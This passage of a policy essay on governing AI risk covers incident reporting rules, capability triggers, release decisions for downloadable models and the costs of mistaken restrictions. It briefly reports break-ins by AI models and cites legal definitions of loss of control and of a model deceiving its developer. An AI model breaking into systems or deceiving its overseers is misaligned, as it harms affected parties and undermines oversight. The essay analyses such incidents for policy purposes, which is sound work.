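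Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan extend the argument for evidence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to become much more capable and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. If so, governments have more time to learn than the speed of model releases suggests. They also call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

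A single attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change, so this reasoning is less reassuring about misuse than about, say, employment. But attackers face delays too, as the novices' slow progress in the laboratory showed. The argument for resilience doesn't depend on who is right, because better detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production would save lives in a natural epidemic even if AI never helped a terrorist. A government can justify part of their cost without evidence about AI, much as shorter queues helped to justify the rule on travel documents. Resilience offers less against loss of control, because it is harder to say what society would have to withstand.

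### Rules that produce evidence

If both camps want more evidence, rules that generate it are the easiest to defend. Such rules are valuable because the evidence might change decisions. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. If a trial like it had a 1% chance of changing a decision, and that change were worth $1 billion, the trial would be worth $10 million on average, about five times its cost.

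Whether the new laws will produce useful evidence depends on their details. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" but defines them narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 seem to fall outside this definition, because nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Yet minor failures like these are AI's closest equivalent to the precursors that nuclear regulators study.

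The EU Code would probably capture more of them. Companies that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack to which their model contributed, within five days. The report must describe the chain of events and, where the company can establish it, the root cause. The Code also asks for data on near misses that may be connected to an incident. A risk modeller would need these details to estimate how far a failure might have gone.

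The public will learn little from AI incident reports in the near future. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. New York's first annual report is due in 2028. Some secrecy is necessary, but totals without descriptions won't show whether the incidents were harmless errors or near-disasters.

Required testing has a different weakness. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments but doesn't specify how to do them, so a company can choose a comparison group or benchmark that suits it. The Code goes further by requiring rigorous, reproducible evaluations and, in most cases, independent outside evaluators. It suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. That minimum is enough for a written exercise but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which gave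 novices eight weeks.

### Triggers agreed in advance

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can sometimes agree on what to do if it appears. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Sceptics can accept such a commitment because it imposes little burden if the ability never appears, and people who are worried can accept it because, if the ability does appear, the argument about what to do won't have to start from scratch.

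In December 2026 Lee (2026) and five colleagues at RAND applied the idea to specialised AI tools for biology in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. They link particular hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds, and the thresholds to policy responses, including steps governments could take before a tool reaches them. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in this way, and that current rules can't respond to a new capability in near real time. Basing thresholds on capabilities also avoids the problem with computing power, since a small tool can cross a threshold as easily as a large one.

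A trigger can be no more reliable than the measurement it depends on, and Anterola and colleagues found no adequate measurement for biological weapons. A written test may set off the trigger too early, while a laboratory trial may not set it off until after the model has been released.

Even an agreed threshold leaves open who has the burden of proof. Suppose safeguards are required if AI doubles a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. In the Active Site trial, the pooled estimate was 1.42 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. With this result, safeguards would apply if the developer had to show that the effect was smaller than a doubling, but not if the government had to show a doubling. People who had agreed on the threshold would still disagree about how to respond to an uncertain result, which is the most likely kind. A useful agreement therefore has to specify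 what happens when the evidence is unclear, who judges it and how long the response lasts.

The EU Code requires companies to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and to describe the safeguards that each level requires. Companies must also estimate when they expect the model to reach the next level, which gives everyone time to prepare. But each company defines its own levels, so two companies could respond differently to the same result.

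### Models that nobody can recall

How much evidence a government should demand also depends on whether it can correct a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous enough to cause $5 billion of expected harm each year that attackers can use it. A trial that would settle the question takes a year, and withholding the model until then would cost $1 billion in lost benefits.

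If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can release the model now and restrict it after a year if the trial goes badly. The expected harm from not waiting is $500 million (10% of $5 billion), which is less than the cost of delay, so the release is worth the risk. If people can download the model, the harm continues after the trial, say for five years, until better defences make the model harmless. The expected harm is then $2.5 billion, so it makes sense to wait, even though the evidence about the model is the same.

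Holding back a model prevents little additional harm if attackers can already download one that is equally capable. This argument does not apply to a model that is more capable than those already available, so the case for demanding evidence before release is strongest for the first developer to reach each new level of capability.

A company can compromise by offering a model only through its own servers for several months before letting anyone download it. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would misuse. It published small versions first and the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear now looks exaggerated, but the precaution only delayed the release by a few months. If OpenAI had published the full model immediately and the fear had proved right, it could not have recalled the copies people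 had downloaded.

### What a mistaken restriction costs

The June order, which may have been a mistake, shows some of the risks of government action. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein notes that they may have included researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Customers abroad learned that Washington could switch off a product overnight. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign buyers to "have a harder time committing" to American AI as a result. The source has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible, and buyers may still worry about another order even though this one was lifted after 19 days.

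A restriction can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. If a company removes a closely monitored model, users could switch to more permissive ones, as the virus researchers did after Anthropic's refusals, and the company would lose the chance to notice the few who are dangerous. Defenders would lose access too. The skills that help an attacker break into a network also help its owner find the weak points first, and a model that could explain how a virus spreads may help people develop a vaccine.

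These costs are usually smaller than those of a catastrophe. A needless rule that costs $1 billion a year would waste $10 billion over a decade, while an epidemic that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion. This favours early action only if the rule has some realistic chance of stopping the epidemic. The comparison also leaves out lost credibility, which is hard to price. If officials restrict a model over a danger that later seems minor, and never publish their evidence, companies and the public will have less reason to believe them when they warn about a biological danger.
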